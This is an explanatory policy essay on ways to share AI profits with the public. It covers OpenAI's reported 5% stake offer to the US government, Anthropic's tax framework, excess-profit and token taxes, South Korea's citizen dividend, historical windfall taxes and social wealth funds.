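Eryk Salvaggio's *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial* (2026) treats OpenAI's paper as marketing by a company that faced stronger competition, was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to live up to its own hype. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" and invites people to challenge them. The company offered research grants of up to $100,000, plus credits for using its models, and had received more than 400 responses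 by June. The paper gives no funding rule, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had in mind a fund worth billions of dollars or trillions.

### The reported offer of 5%

Meanwhile, OpenAI was privately discussing a more specific idea, government stakes, which it had first pitched to the Trump administration in 2025, according to *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026). After Senator Bernie Sanders announced the 50% share levy in June 2026, Altman met him and agreed that the public should own part of the AI companies, but could not support a stake as large as 50%, according to Fortune (2026). A few days later, another Fortune (2026) article, on support for the idea from both parties, reported that industry sources expected a stake of 1% to 5%.

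BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) summarised a Financial Times report of 2 July that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5% stake. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described the talks as early and linked them to rising political pressure on the company. Altman argued that a financial stake is the best way for the public to share in the gains from AI.

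Under the plan, each leading American AI developer would put the same percentage of its stock into a fund like Alaska's. Tom's Hardware valued 5% of OpenAI at about $42.6 billion, based on the $852 billion valuation from its March funding round. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would take part.

OpenAI's contribution would come to a single payment of about $170 for each of the 250 million adults cited in Altman's essay. The levy that Altman proposed in 2021 would have taken almost as large a share of the company in two years, and would have continued after that.

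A government might still do well to accept such a gift of shares. A compulsory levy needs a majority in Congress and would probably face years of lawsuits from shareholders, during which the public would receive nothing. A company that gives its shares willingly has no reason to hide its value or move abroad to avoid paying. The government would get the stake without spending public money and, if it got the stake early, would benefit from any later rise in the company's value. A gift of 5% would not stop a later Congress from taxing AI companies or asking for more.

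Asking every company for the same percentage also addresses one of the hardest problems for the Windfall Clause, the risk that signatories lose investors to rivals that refuse to sign. If all the leading developers gave up 5%, none would gain an advantage over the others. But because the plan depends on everyone taking part, a single reluctant company can delay it.

The government's stake in the chipmaker Intel is an encouraging precedent. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) notes that Intel's shares had risen nearly 400% since the government took 9.9% of the company in August 2025, although other chip stocks rose too. The government acquired that stake under the CHIPS Act, a law that subsidises American chip manufacturing. No similar law covers AI developers, so a gift from them would probably need an act of Congress as well. Fortune reported that placing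 the shares in an existing or new organisation affiliated with the government might avoid this.

Even after the government had the shares, citizens might wait a long time for income from them. AI companies are spending their money on growth, and Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Mueller they would not pay normal dividends "for a very long time". A public fund could sell some of its stock to make payments sooner, but it would then benefit less from any future growth.

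### How the Trump administration responded

President Donald Trump welcomed the idea, telling reporters on 5 June that stakes in AI companies could become "a partnership with the American public" and make people rich (Axios, *Trump*, 2026). He soon added that "the top 12 or 15 executives" would meet to discuss giving something back.

Trump's advisers disagreed about who should hold the shares. According to Mueller, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, tax-favoured investment accounts for children. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund. Altman had originally imagined a mixture of Trump Accounts and the Alaska fund.

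Shares in individual accounts would belong to particular people, who would see their balances rise and fall, while a sovereign wealth fund would let officials manage one large holding and decide how to use the returns. The administration had already given up on a broader sovereign wealth fund in 2025 because of concern about the national debt, so Lutnick's version would have needed much new work.

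In mid-June the administration had not decided, and most of the industry, including executives at Microsoft and Meta, was unenthusiastic. On 12 June the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's latest models, which threatened to make any meeting with the companies tense. Some Republicans also had doubts. Senator Cynthia Lummis called the plan a "head-scratcher", and Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, reported that David Sacks had warned against government equity while the president was considering it. One AI lobbyist doubted that any company, even those that had praised the idea, would make a real effort to carry it out.

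The last detailed accounts of the talks date from early July, when a person familiar with them told Axios they were "very preliminary". The talks do not appear to have produced an agreement by early December. The most concrete step of the autumn was Anthropic's October plan for its own fund, in which neither the government nor the public would have a stake.

### Anthropic's taxes and its founders' pledges

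Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has emphasized taxes more than gifts of stock. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he argued that powerful AI could bring both very fast growth and extreme inequality. Governments have usually hesitated to redistribute much for fear of slowing the economy. If AI made growth easy, he wrote, the hard part would be letting everyone share in it.

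Amodei wanted governments to start by measuring job losses and trying to slow them. They could offer tax incentives to employers who avoid layoffs, or wage insurance, which pays people part or all of the difference when they have to take a lower-paid job. If AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, a large part of the labour force would probably need long-term income support. That could include a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains could pay for the support. Amodei did not suggest tax rates or offer any Anthropic shares.

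The essay accompanied Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026), whose recommendations depend on how badly AI disrupts employment. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* summarises the framework's three stages. Governments would start now with wage insurance and capital accounts, which give people investments before any disruption. They would expand unemployment insurance if unemployment rose to recession levels, and would introduce new taxes, along with payments similar to a basic income, only if unemployment became unprecedented.

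Under Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a page on its website, the government would let more people open capital accounts and hold more kinds of assets in them if unemployment stood at 5%. Axios reported that Anthropic wanted to give priority to people whose jobs are exposed to AI. The accounts resemble Bessent's plan, but Anthropic did not offer to put its own stock in them.

A signatory to the Windfall Clause would owe money once its profits became enormous, whether or not anyone had lost a job. Under its own framework, Anthropic would support new taxes only after harm to workers, so an AI company could earn a windfall and pay nothing extra while unemployment remained ordinary. Anthropic recognised part of this problem and advised governments to also watch wages, underemployment and labour's share of national income, because people may keep their jobs while their pay gets worse.

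Anthropic also committed $200 million to an Economic Futures Research Fund, which Fortune (2026) said would pay for research trials and evaluations of promising policies. Anthropic's *Economic Research* lists five priorities for the fund, including ways for workers to acquire stakes in AI-driven growth before disruption begins. The fund would help governments choose policies but would not pay for carrying them out. The $200 million is less than 2% of Anthropic's revenue in one quarter of 2026.

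The founders have promised far more than that from their own fortunes. In January 2026 Amodei warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" and noted that Elon Musk, with nearly $700 billion, was already richer than John D. Rockefeller at his peak. Fortune (2026) reported that all seven co-founders were pledging to donate 80% of their wealth. Forbes estimated at the time that each was worth about $3.7 billion, so the combined pledge was worth roughly $21 billion.

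Anthropic's stock market listing has since made the pledge much more valuable. At the company's value after its first day of trading, 80% of the founders' combined stake would be worth around $100 billion, more than twice the value of OpenAI's proposed 5%. The founders can't sell that much stock at once without lowering its price, and its value could fall substantially before they give it away.

Personal pledges are easier to carry out than a levy or a gift by the company because the founders don't need a vote from Congress or approval from other shareholders. They can also fund work in any country. But a general promise to give money away does not name a charity that could go to court to enforce it, and the founders decide when to give and which causes to support.

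### What a gift might buy

Many critics suspect that OpenAI's real aim is political protection. The 5% offer became public while the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models. Axios pointed out that if the government accepted the stake, it would have a financial interest in any decision to restrict those models. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win the administration's favour, and other investors compared it to a publicity stunt.

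The money alone would give officials little reason to go easy on OpenAI. If a safety rule cut the company's value by 10%, or about $85 billion, a public fund with 5% of the stock would lose about $4.3 billion, or about $17 for each American adult. Officials might care more about the embarrassment of a failed investment, especially if they had put the shares into accounts that millions of families could check. A larger stake would worsen this conflict of interest, so the objection is stronger against public ownership of half the company.

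A government stake could also encourage a bailout. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the White House in November 2025 to demand assurances that taxpayers would not rescue OpenAI or its competitors. Quartz explained that a government that owns part of an AI company has a strong incentive to save it. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations discussion *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* thought that OpenAI was in financial trouble and wanted the government as its "chief salesperson". After the government took its stake in Intel, Lutnick reportedly called other technology executives, including Musk and Apple's Tim Cook. That kind of help would benefit OpenAI greatly and could take business from smaller competitors.

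The gift might also protect OpenAI's owners from a larger levy. At the March valuation, giving up 5% would cost them $42.6 billion and a 50% levy would cost them $426 billion, so the gift would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of such a levy by about ten percentage points. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, told the government on social media to tax the companies instead.

OpenAI declined to comment when the Financial Times reported the offer, according to Tom's Hardware. Earlier that week, Altman wrote in the same newspaper that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules" and proposed a US-led international forum to set standards. OpenAI's policy paper likewise opposed using regulation to protect established companies. But Altman also said that the government's process for approving new models was not quite "optimal". Axios suggested that the forum could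 let Washington invest in AI companies while regulating them less.

OpenAI was pitching government stakes in 2025, months before the delay to its models, and Altman had argued for public ownership of shares since 2021. The delay therefore can't be where the idea came from, but it may explain why OpenAI pursued it that summer.

This suspicion fits Anthropic less well. In the same essay that discussed taxes, Amodei called for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and for government power to block unsafe releases. He also rejected the view that AI companies merely have a public relations problem, saying that people are right to see real risks. These positions would invite more regulation, although Anthropic could still hope that its support for taxes and its founders' generosity would make harsher measures less likely.

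The government can also put pressure on the companies. Mueller doubted that public stakes would ever happen, but noted that Trump is hard for companies to refuse and that the export controls on Anthropic could become a step towards getting shares from AI companies. A company that needs officials' permission to sell its models may not feel free to refuse when they ask for a gift.

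## Taxing AI profits in cash

A government can take a share of AI profits by taxing them. A tax applies even to companies that would never have volunteered a share, and competitors pay the same rate. It also raises cash, which an elected legislature can spend on whatever it considers most urgent.

### The case for compulsion

OpenAI's proposed gift of shares depended on other developers matching it, but a tax needs no agreement among companies. O'Keefe and colleagues worried most that a company that signed the Windfall Clause would lose investors to a rival that hadn't. A tax removes that danger, at least among companies that pay tax in the same country.

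Anthropic's founders will choose which causes receive their money, whereas voters can remove a legislature that spends tax revenue badly. A legislature can also change the tax rate as it learns how profitable AI turns out to be.

Governments may badly need the money. About three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, according to Ramzanali (2026) in *34 Ways to Tax AI*. If AI shifts income from wages to profits, that revenue will fall just as more people need support. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, modelled this shift and found that the most a government can raise by taxing wages, as a share of output, falls towards zero as capital's share of income approaches 100%. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, compared the possible upheaval to the economic shifts that led to modern income tax and value-added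 tax.

Ramzanali adds that the public has already paid for much of AI, through decades of government research and then through tax breaks for data centres and investors. Ramzanali also cites an October 2026 poll in which 64% of voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, even OpenAI backed higher taxes in its April policy paper, on capital gains for the rich, on companies' "sustained AI-driven returns" and on automated labour.

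### Corporate income tax

A corporate income tax takes a percentage of what a company has left after deducting its costs. At the US federal rate of 21%, a company with $1.2 trillion in taxable profits would owe $252 billion, about 23 times what it would donate under the Windfall Clause's sample brackets.

The best-known AI developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, currently pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable, Ramzanali writes. The companies that sell them chips and computing power, or build AI into existing products, make large profits but often pay far less than the 21% statutory rate. Ramzanali quotes effective federal rates of 7.9% for Alphabet, 3.6% for Meta, 2.4% for Microsoft and 1.4% for Amazon. These four companies and Nvidia together received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025.

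One of the breaks is bonus depreciation. Suppose a company buys $10 billion of servers that will last five years. Ordinary accounting would spread the cost over those years, but bonus depreciation lets the company deduct it all at once. If the company keeps buying more servers each year, it can keep postponing its tax.

Closing such breaks would raise money without a new tax, but it could also discourage investment. Economists call the minimum profit investors need to put money into a project, given its risk, the normal return. Korinek and Lockwood explain that deductions for depreciation and interest roughly exempt this return from corporate tax. A company that borrows to buy equipment, writes it off early and also deducts the interest can even end up with a subsidy.

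### Excess profits tax

An excess profits tax falls only on profits above the normal return, which economists call rents. If *P* is a company's profit, *K* the capital invested in it, *r* the normal rate of return and *t* the tax rate, then

tax = *t* × (*P* − *r* × *K*).

Suppose Tarn, the invented AI company, makes a profit of $100 million a year, its owners have invested $500 million, and the normal return is 8%. The first $40 million of profit is exempt, and a 50% tax on the other $60 million raises $30 million. An ordinary 30% tax on the whole profit would raise the same amount.

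The two taxes would affect Tarn's decision to expand differently. Suppose it could invest another $100 million and earn $8 million a year, just enough to satisfy investors. The ordinary tax, assuming no deduction for the cost of the capital, would take $2.4 million of that and leave a return of 5.6%, so Tarn would cancel the project. Under the excess profits tax, the exemption and the profit would both grow by $8 million, so Tarn would owe nothing extra and could go ahead.

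Korinek and Lockwood favour heavy taxes on rents wherever governments can identify them. They expect AI to make these taxes more valuable, because a concentrated industry could earn large monopoly profits. Rents can also come from things nobody can reproduce, such as land, radio spectrum and perhaps unique datasets.

It is hard to tell a rent from a reward for taking risks. Suppose investors put $100 million into each of ten AI start-ups. Nine return nothing and the tenth pays back $1,080 million a year later. The investors as a group have earned 8%, the normal return, but the successful company seems to have an excess profit of $972 million. A 50% tax on that excess would take $486 million and leave the group with $594 million from its $1 billion investment, so few people would fund the next ten start-ups.

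A government could avoid this by sharing losses at the same rate. Each failed company fell $108 million short of a normal return, so it would receive $54 million. The nine refunds would total $486 million, the amount the successful company paid, and the government would raise nothing because the group earned no rent. Korinek and Lockwood warn that such symmetry is hard to achieve in practice. Full refunds would also be politically awkward. OpenAI projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, so a 50% tax with full refunds would have obliged the Treasury to pay the company at least $7 billion.

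A cash-flow tax gives similar results without anyone having to estimate the normal return. Companies deduct all their investment immediately but cannot deduct interest. At a 50% rate, the government in effect pays half the cost of every project and takes half of what it later earns. This also works only if the government refunds the tax value of deductions to companies without profits.

### Capital gains and wealth

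Governments can also tax the people who own AI companies. A capital gains tax applies to the increase in an asset's value, usually when the owner sells it. Each of Anthropic's seven founders owns shares worth roughly $19 billion at the first day's closing price, almost all of it gain, and owes no capital gains tax on them until they sell. Under US law, the founders also avoid the tax on shares they give to charity, and they have pledged to give away 80% of their stock.

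Owners can postpone the tax by holding on to their shares, which discourages them from moving money to better investments. Ramzanali's list includes raising the rate and repealing an exemption that can let early investors in small companies avoid tax on some of their gains from successful start-ups.

A wealth tax avoids the problem of postponement by charging people each year a percentage of everything they own. At 2%, each Anthropic founder would owe about $370 million a year. Private companies are harder to value than listed ones, and owners may have to sell shares to pay the tax. A wealth tax also takes a larger share of low returns than of high ones. At 2%, it takes half the income from an asset that yields 4%, but only a twentieth of the income from one that yields 40%. It taxes expected monopoly profits only to the extent that share prices already include them.

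### Computing power, AI use and automated labour

Other proposals would tax AI itself instead of the profits from it. These taxes could collect money even from a company that makes a loss. But they would also make useful AI more expensive, even when no one was earning an excess profit.

A compute tax would fall on the chips that run AI models, or on the number of calculations they perform. A token tax would fall on use, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes. AI companies already count tokens to bill customers.

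*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of token taxes, concedes that calculations may be easier to audit than tokens. It favours tokens because they track the work AI does more steadily. If engineers halve the computing power needed to produce the same answer, revenue from a compute tax halves while revenue from a token tax stays the same. But the amount of work a token represents can also vary. A developer could reduce its tax bill by packing more text into each token, and a thousand tokens of idle chat would be taxed the same as a thousand tokens of medical research.

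Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI services only when consumers buy them. If businesses paid too, the tax could build up along a chain of production. A software company would pay it on AI used to write a program, a bank would pay it again on AI used to run the program, and both taxes would add to what the bank's customers pay. Value-added tax avoids this by refunding the tax businesses pay on their purchases. Korinek and Lockwood oppose taxing chips and robots for revenue at this stage, except as a fallback, because such taxes discourage productive investment. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) similarly argues for treating AI software separately from the hardware that runs it.

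An automation tax would charge employers who replace workers with machines. The government first has to decide what counts as a replacement. A warehouse robot might qualify, but so might a spreadsheet, and a new company that never hires any clerks has nobody to replace. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, cites scholars who doubt that officials could define or administer such a tax. It also describes research suggesting that South Korea's policy on tax credits for automation, often called the first robot tax, might be a cost-effective way to create jobs.

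The strongest arguments for taxing automation concern its effects on workers more than the revenue. The survey cites Falk and Tsoukalas, who argue that a company that lays people off ignores the harm to other businesses when those people stop spending. A tax equal to that harm would make the company take it into account. Korinek and Lockwood also cite research showing that taxing robots can steer inventors towards tools that make workers more productive, although this stops helping once labour has lost most of its value. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) found that a government should start taxing AI once it is good enough that office workers consider moving to manual jobs.

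American politicians took up several of these ideas in 2026. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes progressive proposals before the midterm elections, from token taxes to a tax on data centres' energy use, and names Senator Elizabeth Warren as a leading supporter of taxing the industry. In September, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported on a bill that would pay for work in construction, child care and elder care if AI caused mass unemployment. No federal token tax appears to have become law by early December.

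In *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) propose a tax that would make the public a co-owner of AI.

### South Korea's citizen dividend

South Korea has come closest to paying citizens from taxes on an AI boom. Its chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix have earned unusually large profits from demand for AI, so the government expects to collect much more corporate tax.

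On 12 May 2026 South Korea's presidential policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, suggested on Facebook that citizens should receive a dividend from AI profits. The country's main share index fell by as much as 5.1% as investors tried to work out what he meant. It recovered some of the loss when he explained that he wanted to use "excess tax revenue", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Korea Roils Market by Floating 'Citizen Dividend' From AI* (2026). Financial News' *Kim Yong-beom Calls for Sharing AI Gains Through a Universal Citizen Dividend* (2026) reported the same day that the president's office called the idea a personal view.

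In August the budget ministry announced a Future Fund instead. The Korea Times' *Korea to launch 'future fund' with 'windfall revenue' amid chip boom* (2026) explains that the fund would receive "windfall revenue", meaning tax receipts that rise above their long-term trend because of a structural change in the economy. The ministry planned to invest the money in young people, education, poorer regions and industries such as AI and nuclear fusion.

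Kim Min-seok, who leads the ruling Democratic Party, then proposed reviving the dividend as a "K-Bonus" paid from excess tax revenue (Kim 2026, *Chip boom, shrinking incomes*, 6 December). Household income had fallen 2.1% after inflation in the third quarter, despite the chip boom. One version would use a fifth of the Future Fund's planned spending for next year to give each person about 150,000 won, or $114. Even using all of that spending would give each person only about 750,000 won.

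The K-Bonus also has a legal problem. The government may adjust the fund's spending by up to 20%, but only among existing programmes. A fiscal researcher told the newspaper that a dividend would therefore need a supplementary budget. The opposition called the proposal effectively a bribe for voters, and warned that it would add to inflation while the central bank was raising interest rates. Unlike a charity's trustees, the government must get parliament's approval before it can spend the money.

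### What earlier windfall taxes raised

Governments have often taxed sudden profits before, with very mixed results.

| Tax | Revenue expected | Revenue raised | How companies responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crude oil tax, 1980 to 1988 | $393 billion by 1990 | $80 billion, or $38 billion after offsets | Produced an estimated 1.2% to 8% less oil |
| UK tax on privatised utilities, 1997 | £5.2 billion | About £5.2 billion | Paid in two instalments; some research links the tax to later job losses |
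| UK energy profits levy, from 2022 | £41.6 billion over several years, as forecast in November 2022 | About £1.8 billion in the first instalment, a quarter below forecast | The largest North Sea producer cut jobs |

The American tax took a share of the difference between the market price of oil and a base price set by law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of the 1980s*, so it was not really a tax on profits. If a major company sold a barrel from an older field at the 1980 world price of $32.37, and the base price was $12.81, it would have owed 70% of the difference, or about $13.70.

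The forecasts were based on a large rise in the price of oil, but the price fell, while inflation adjustments pushed the base price up. By 1988 the world price was $13.25 and the base price for the same kind of oil was $19.54, so there was no windfall left to tax. Yearly revenue had fallen from $22 billion in 1982 to $15 million in 1987. Companies could also deduct the tax from their taxable income, which cost the Treasury about $37 billion in other revenue. Congress repealed the tax in 1988, partly because it was a burden to administer and had made the country more dependent on foreign oil.

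Oil companies owed this tax on each barrel they sold, even if their costs were high, but the law capped it at 90% of the profit on that barrel. The tax therefore gave them a reason to pump less. A token tax would have much the same effect, because each additional answer from an AI model would cost more. The Congressional Research Service expected an additional tax on oil companies' actual profits to have little effect on production in the short run but to reduce investment in the industry over time.

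Britain's utilities tax collected what the government expected because it applied to past gains, which companies could no longer change. Parliament set the rate at 23% in the *Finance (No 2) Act 1997* (1997). Bond, Klemm and Simpson (2001), in *Labour and Business Taxes*, explain that the government taxed the difference between the price at which it had sold each company and a more realistic value, based on profits in the first four years after the sale. More than 30 companies had to pay.

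But many of the investors who had made the gains had sold their shares soon after privatisation, so the tax fell on whoever owned the shares when news of it reached the market. A late tax on AI could also miss the investors who made the gains. Anthropic's early investors can eventually sell their shares to the public, and if Congress then taxed the company's past profits, pension funds that had paid the full market price would bear much of the cost.

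Revenue from the energy levy also depended heavily on prices. Britain introduced the levy in May 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up oil and gas prices, and later raised the rate to 35%. That brought the total tax on North Sea profits to 75%, according to a Treasury answer published by Parallel Parliament. City A.M.'s *What windfall?* reported that the first instalment was £600 million below forecast, though some of the missing money may only have been late. The Office for Budget Responsibility's *The cost of the Government's energy support policies* reports that expected receipts from energy windfall taxes were cut by £7.1 billion, to £6.0 billion, as wholesale prices fell.

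The levy's design also reduced what it could collect. The New Economics Foundation, a campaigning think tank, estimated in *The windfall tax was supposed to rein in fossil fuel profits* (2023) that a loophole would give oil and gas companies up to £18 billion over three years. Energy Voice reported job cuts at Harbour Energy, the largest producer, amid warnings about the levy's effect on the industry.

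A tax that raises less than expected has not always failed. When oil became cheaper, the expected windfall went to customers instead, and competition between AI companies could also shift profits to customers. But a government that promised every citizen a fixed income from AI profits would have to find the money elsewhere if those profits never came.

### Profits that move abroad

A multinational company can reduce its tax by choosing where it reports its profits. Suppose an American AI company transfers the rights to its model to a subsidiary in a country with a 5% tax rate. The company's other offices pay the subsidiary $8 billion a year to use the model and deduct the payments as a cost. The subsidiary pays $400 million in tax on that income instead of the $1.68 billion due at a 21% rate, although American taxes on foreign income might recover part of the difference.

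Tax authorities try to prevent this by requiring the company to use the price that two unrelated companies would agree on. They can look up the market price of a barrel of oil, but nobody sells the full rights to a leading AI model on an open market, so the company has a lot of freedom to choose a price that suits it.

The global minimum tax, which more than 130 countries agreed to in 2021, is meant to reduce the gain from such arrangements. It sets a minimum rate of 15% for multinationals with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. In the example, the subsidiary would owe roughly another $800 million, cutting the saving from $1.28 billion to $480 million. The subsidiary's own country can collect the extra tax. Under the original design, the parent company's country could collect it if the subsidiary's country did not, and other countries where the group operated could collect it if neither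 did.

The United States never adopted these rules, and in January 2026 the countries involved agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from most of them. A country can still charge the minimum tax on profits that American companies report there, but if it doesn't, other countries can no longer charge it instead. These groups are subject to US minimum taxes. Since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all American, the global agreement now constrains the leading AI companies much less than the countries that negotiated it intended.

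Governments could instead tax companies according to where their customers are. Altman suggested this for the 2021 share levy, and several countries already charge digital services taxes on revenue from local users. A company can move its legal rights to another country much more easily than it can move its customers. But a tax on revenue applies even when a company makes no profit, and the US government has threatened tariffs against countries that impose one. Canada abandoned its digital services tax in June 2025 to restart trade talks with Washington.

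### Whether the best tax on capital is zero

The economic argument against taxing profits at all rests on the Chamley–Judd result, which the forum commenter Larks used against the Windfall Clause. A tax on investment returns cuts a person's future spending by a larger share the longer they save. Someone who invests $100 at 5% has $432 after thirty years, but only $281 if each year's return is taxed at 30%. The tax cuts their future spending by 35%, compared with 1.4% for someone who invests for one year. People respond by saving less, so workers eventually have fewer machines and lower wages.

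Korinek and Lockwood accept much of this argument. While people remain the main consumers, they would mostly tax consumption and give everyone an equal payment from the proceeds. In their model, a 25% tax on consumption has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a one-time 20% tax on existing wealth, and it does not penalise people who save for longer. Shareholders would pay it whenever they spent their AI fortunes.

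But the argument concerns only the normal return, so it gives no reason to spare monopoly profits, which by definition exceed the return investors needed. Korinek and Lockwood's proof also assumes that people can borrow freely and that differences in their earning power never change. Korinek and Lockwood accept some taxation of the normal return where evasion or other practical problems limit consumption taxes. They acknowledge that other specialists, including Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez, recommend taxing capital income more generally.

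The argument breaks down further if AI comes to own most capital and reinvests what it earns, or if a few owners already have more than they could ever want to spend. A tax on human consumption would then miss most of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood compare this economy to a growing tree from which people harvest a little each year. If β measures how much people value next year's consumption relative to this year's, their simplest model gives an ideal yearly tax on AI capital of

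τ = 1 − β.

At the common estimate of 0.96 for β, the rate is 4%. With different assumptions about people's preferences and a 20% return on AI capital, it rises to about 11%. Taking more would help people today but leave less capital to grow for later generations.

### Whether taxes would slow AI

Even a tax aimed only at rents could discourage invention. A developer may spend billions of dollars in the hope of a temporary monopoly, and profits that look excessive afterwards may be what made the investment worthwhile. Korinek and Lockwood therefore distinguish between rents that investors could expect from the beginning and high profits that reward an earlier gamble. Tax officials would find it hard to tell the two apart, especially in an industry where nobody knows the normal return.

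A tax on past profits avoids some of this problem, since no company can go back and invest less. Chennells argued in *The windfall tax* (1997) that such a tax should be efficient if people believe the government will never repeat it. Bond and colleagues credited Britain's Labour government with keeping its promise not to repeat the tax up to 2001, by which time it had resisted calls to tax banks and oil producers. The energy levy came two decades later, under another government. The Institute for Government notes another complaint about retrospective taxes, which is that companies deserve to know the rules before they act.

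Announcing a tax in advance would answer that complaint, but companies could change their plans to avoid it. The Economics Observatory's *Levies on energy profits* reports that researchers mostly oppose one-off windfall taxes, particularly on future profits, because they make investment riskier and encourage companies to leave. A permanent excess profits tax with refunds for losses would be more predictable. The Tax Policy Center, writing about oil, also considers a well-designed tax on rents efficient and progressive, and would start by ending the industry's existing tax breaks.

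Some people would welcome slower development because they consider advanced AI dangerous. Korinek and Lockwood deliberately leave that question out and analyze only how to raise revenue. A tax on computing power would be a better way to slow development than a tax on rents, because it would make training a large model more expensive even for a company that never earned a profit.

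## Public ownership through a wealth fund, with and without votes

A tax on AI companies gives the public a share of each year's profits. If the public owned part of the companies through a social wealth fund, it would receive dividends and also gain when share prices rose. Supporters of such funds disagree about whether the fund should vote its shares. Some want it to collect its income and leave management alone, while others, including Senator Bernie Sanders, want the public to help run the companies.

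### Why the left wants to own shares

AI developers trained their models on work that other people produced. Senator Bernie Sanders concluded in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that the resulting wealth should benefit everyone. He complained that companies had used books, songs, journalism and computer code without permission or payment, according to *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI* (Gioino, 2026). In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, the law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz also present public shares as compensation, since the models would be worthless without the public's data. Taxpayers also paid for much of the research behind AI.

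This argument supports some payment, but it doesn't show that the payment should be half of each company. The training data came from people around the world, but Sanders would pay only Americans. He would also tax companies that sell chips, and the argument fits them less well than the companies that train models. Almost every business also relies on knowledge it didn't create. The economist Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, accepts this and would make companies in every industry contribute.

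Another argument for a fund is that it would last longer than a welfare payment. A legislature can cut a tax or a benefit in a single budget, but to close a wealth fund it has to decide what happens to the assets, and people who receive money from the fund have a reason to object. Alaska's fund, for example, has survived for fifty years.

Governments can reverse public ownership, however. Britain sold its state-owned utilities in the 1980s and 1990s. According to an article from the conservative Hoover Institution, the US Social Security Act of 1935 was supposed to build up a large reserve for pensions, but Congress had largely abandoned the plan within four years.

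The left also expects ownership to reduce inequality more directly than taxes on wages and profits can. Matt Bruenig, who runs the left-wing think tank People's Policy Project, made this case in Phenomenal World's *Wealth Begets Wealth*. Moving shares from rich people to a common fund immediately makes the distribution of wealth more equal, and the dividends then make incomes more equal every year.

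### Collecting income without managing companies

James Meade, the British economist who wanted the state to hold shares and pay citizens a dividend, was worried about automation. In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), he imagined an economy in which machines made most goods and a few people owned the machines. Industry would need so few workers that wages would fall, and many people would end up as servants to the rich. Trade unions could do little about this, so Meade wanted to spread ownership of property instead.

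Meade later described one way to do this as "topsy-turvy nationalisation", because it reversed what Britain had done after the war. Suppose a government borrows £100 million at 5% interest to buy a company that earns £6 million a year. The government has to run the company but keeps only £1 million a year after interest. If it instead owned £100 million of shares and had no debt, it would keep all £6 million, and private managers would run the company. In *Agathotopia* (1989), Meade imagined a state that owned about half of the country's capital in this way and paid the income equally to all citizens.

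The difficulty is getting the shares. A government that won't borrow to buy them has to collect more in taxes than it spends, probably for decades. Under later proposals, the government would take shares directly from companies to shorten the wait.

Varoufakis suggested in 2016 that every company listing on the stock market should give a percentage of its shares to a public trust. The trust would use its dividends to fund a universal basic dividend, separate from the welfare system. He preferred this to a tax-funded basic income, which sets people who work against people who don't. He argued that companies such as Google owe part of their capital to publicly funded research and to the users whose searches improve their products.

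Varoufakis did not fix a percentage. A 10% levy on Anthropic's November 2026 listing would have given the trust shares worth about $130 billion at the first day's closing price, or roughly $380 per American. But Anthropic would have contributed nothing while it was private, and a levy on listings gives companies a reason to stay private longer. Sam Altman's 2021 plan dealt with this by requiring large private companies to build up a debt in shares.

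The most detailed American version is Bruenig's 2018 paper for the People's Policy Project, "Social Wealth Fund for America". Under his plan, the federal government would create an American Solidarity Fund, give every adult one share, and gradually add stocks, bonds and property to the fund. Nobody could sell their share, but everyone would receive an equal dividend each year. Russia had no such ban on selling in the 1990s, when it gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply, and a small group of businessmen soon owned much of the country's industry.

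In These Times reported that dividends from Bruenig's fund could reach several thousand dollars. Paying $3,000 a year to 250 million adults would cost $750 billion annually. If the fund paid out 4% of its value each year, it would need nearly $19 trillion of assets to cover that.

In *Just Say No to Bernie Sanders's AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the economist Dean Baker proposed changing how companies pay corporate income tax. Every corporation, not just AI companies, would give the government non-voting shares in proportion to the tax rate. At the current rate of 21%, Tarn, the invented company with 100 shares, would issue about 27 new ones. The government would then own 21% of Tarn and receive 21% of everything it paid to shareholders.

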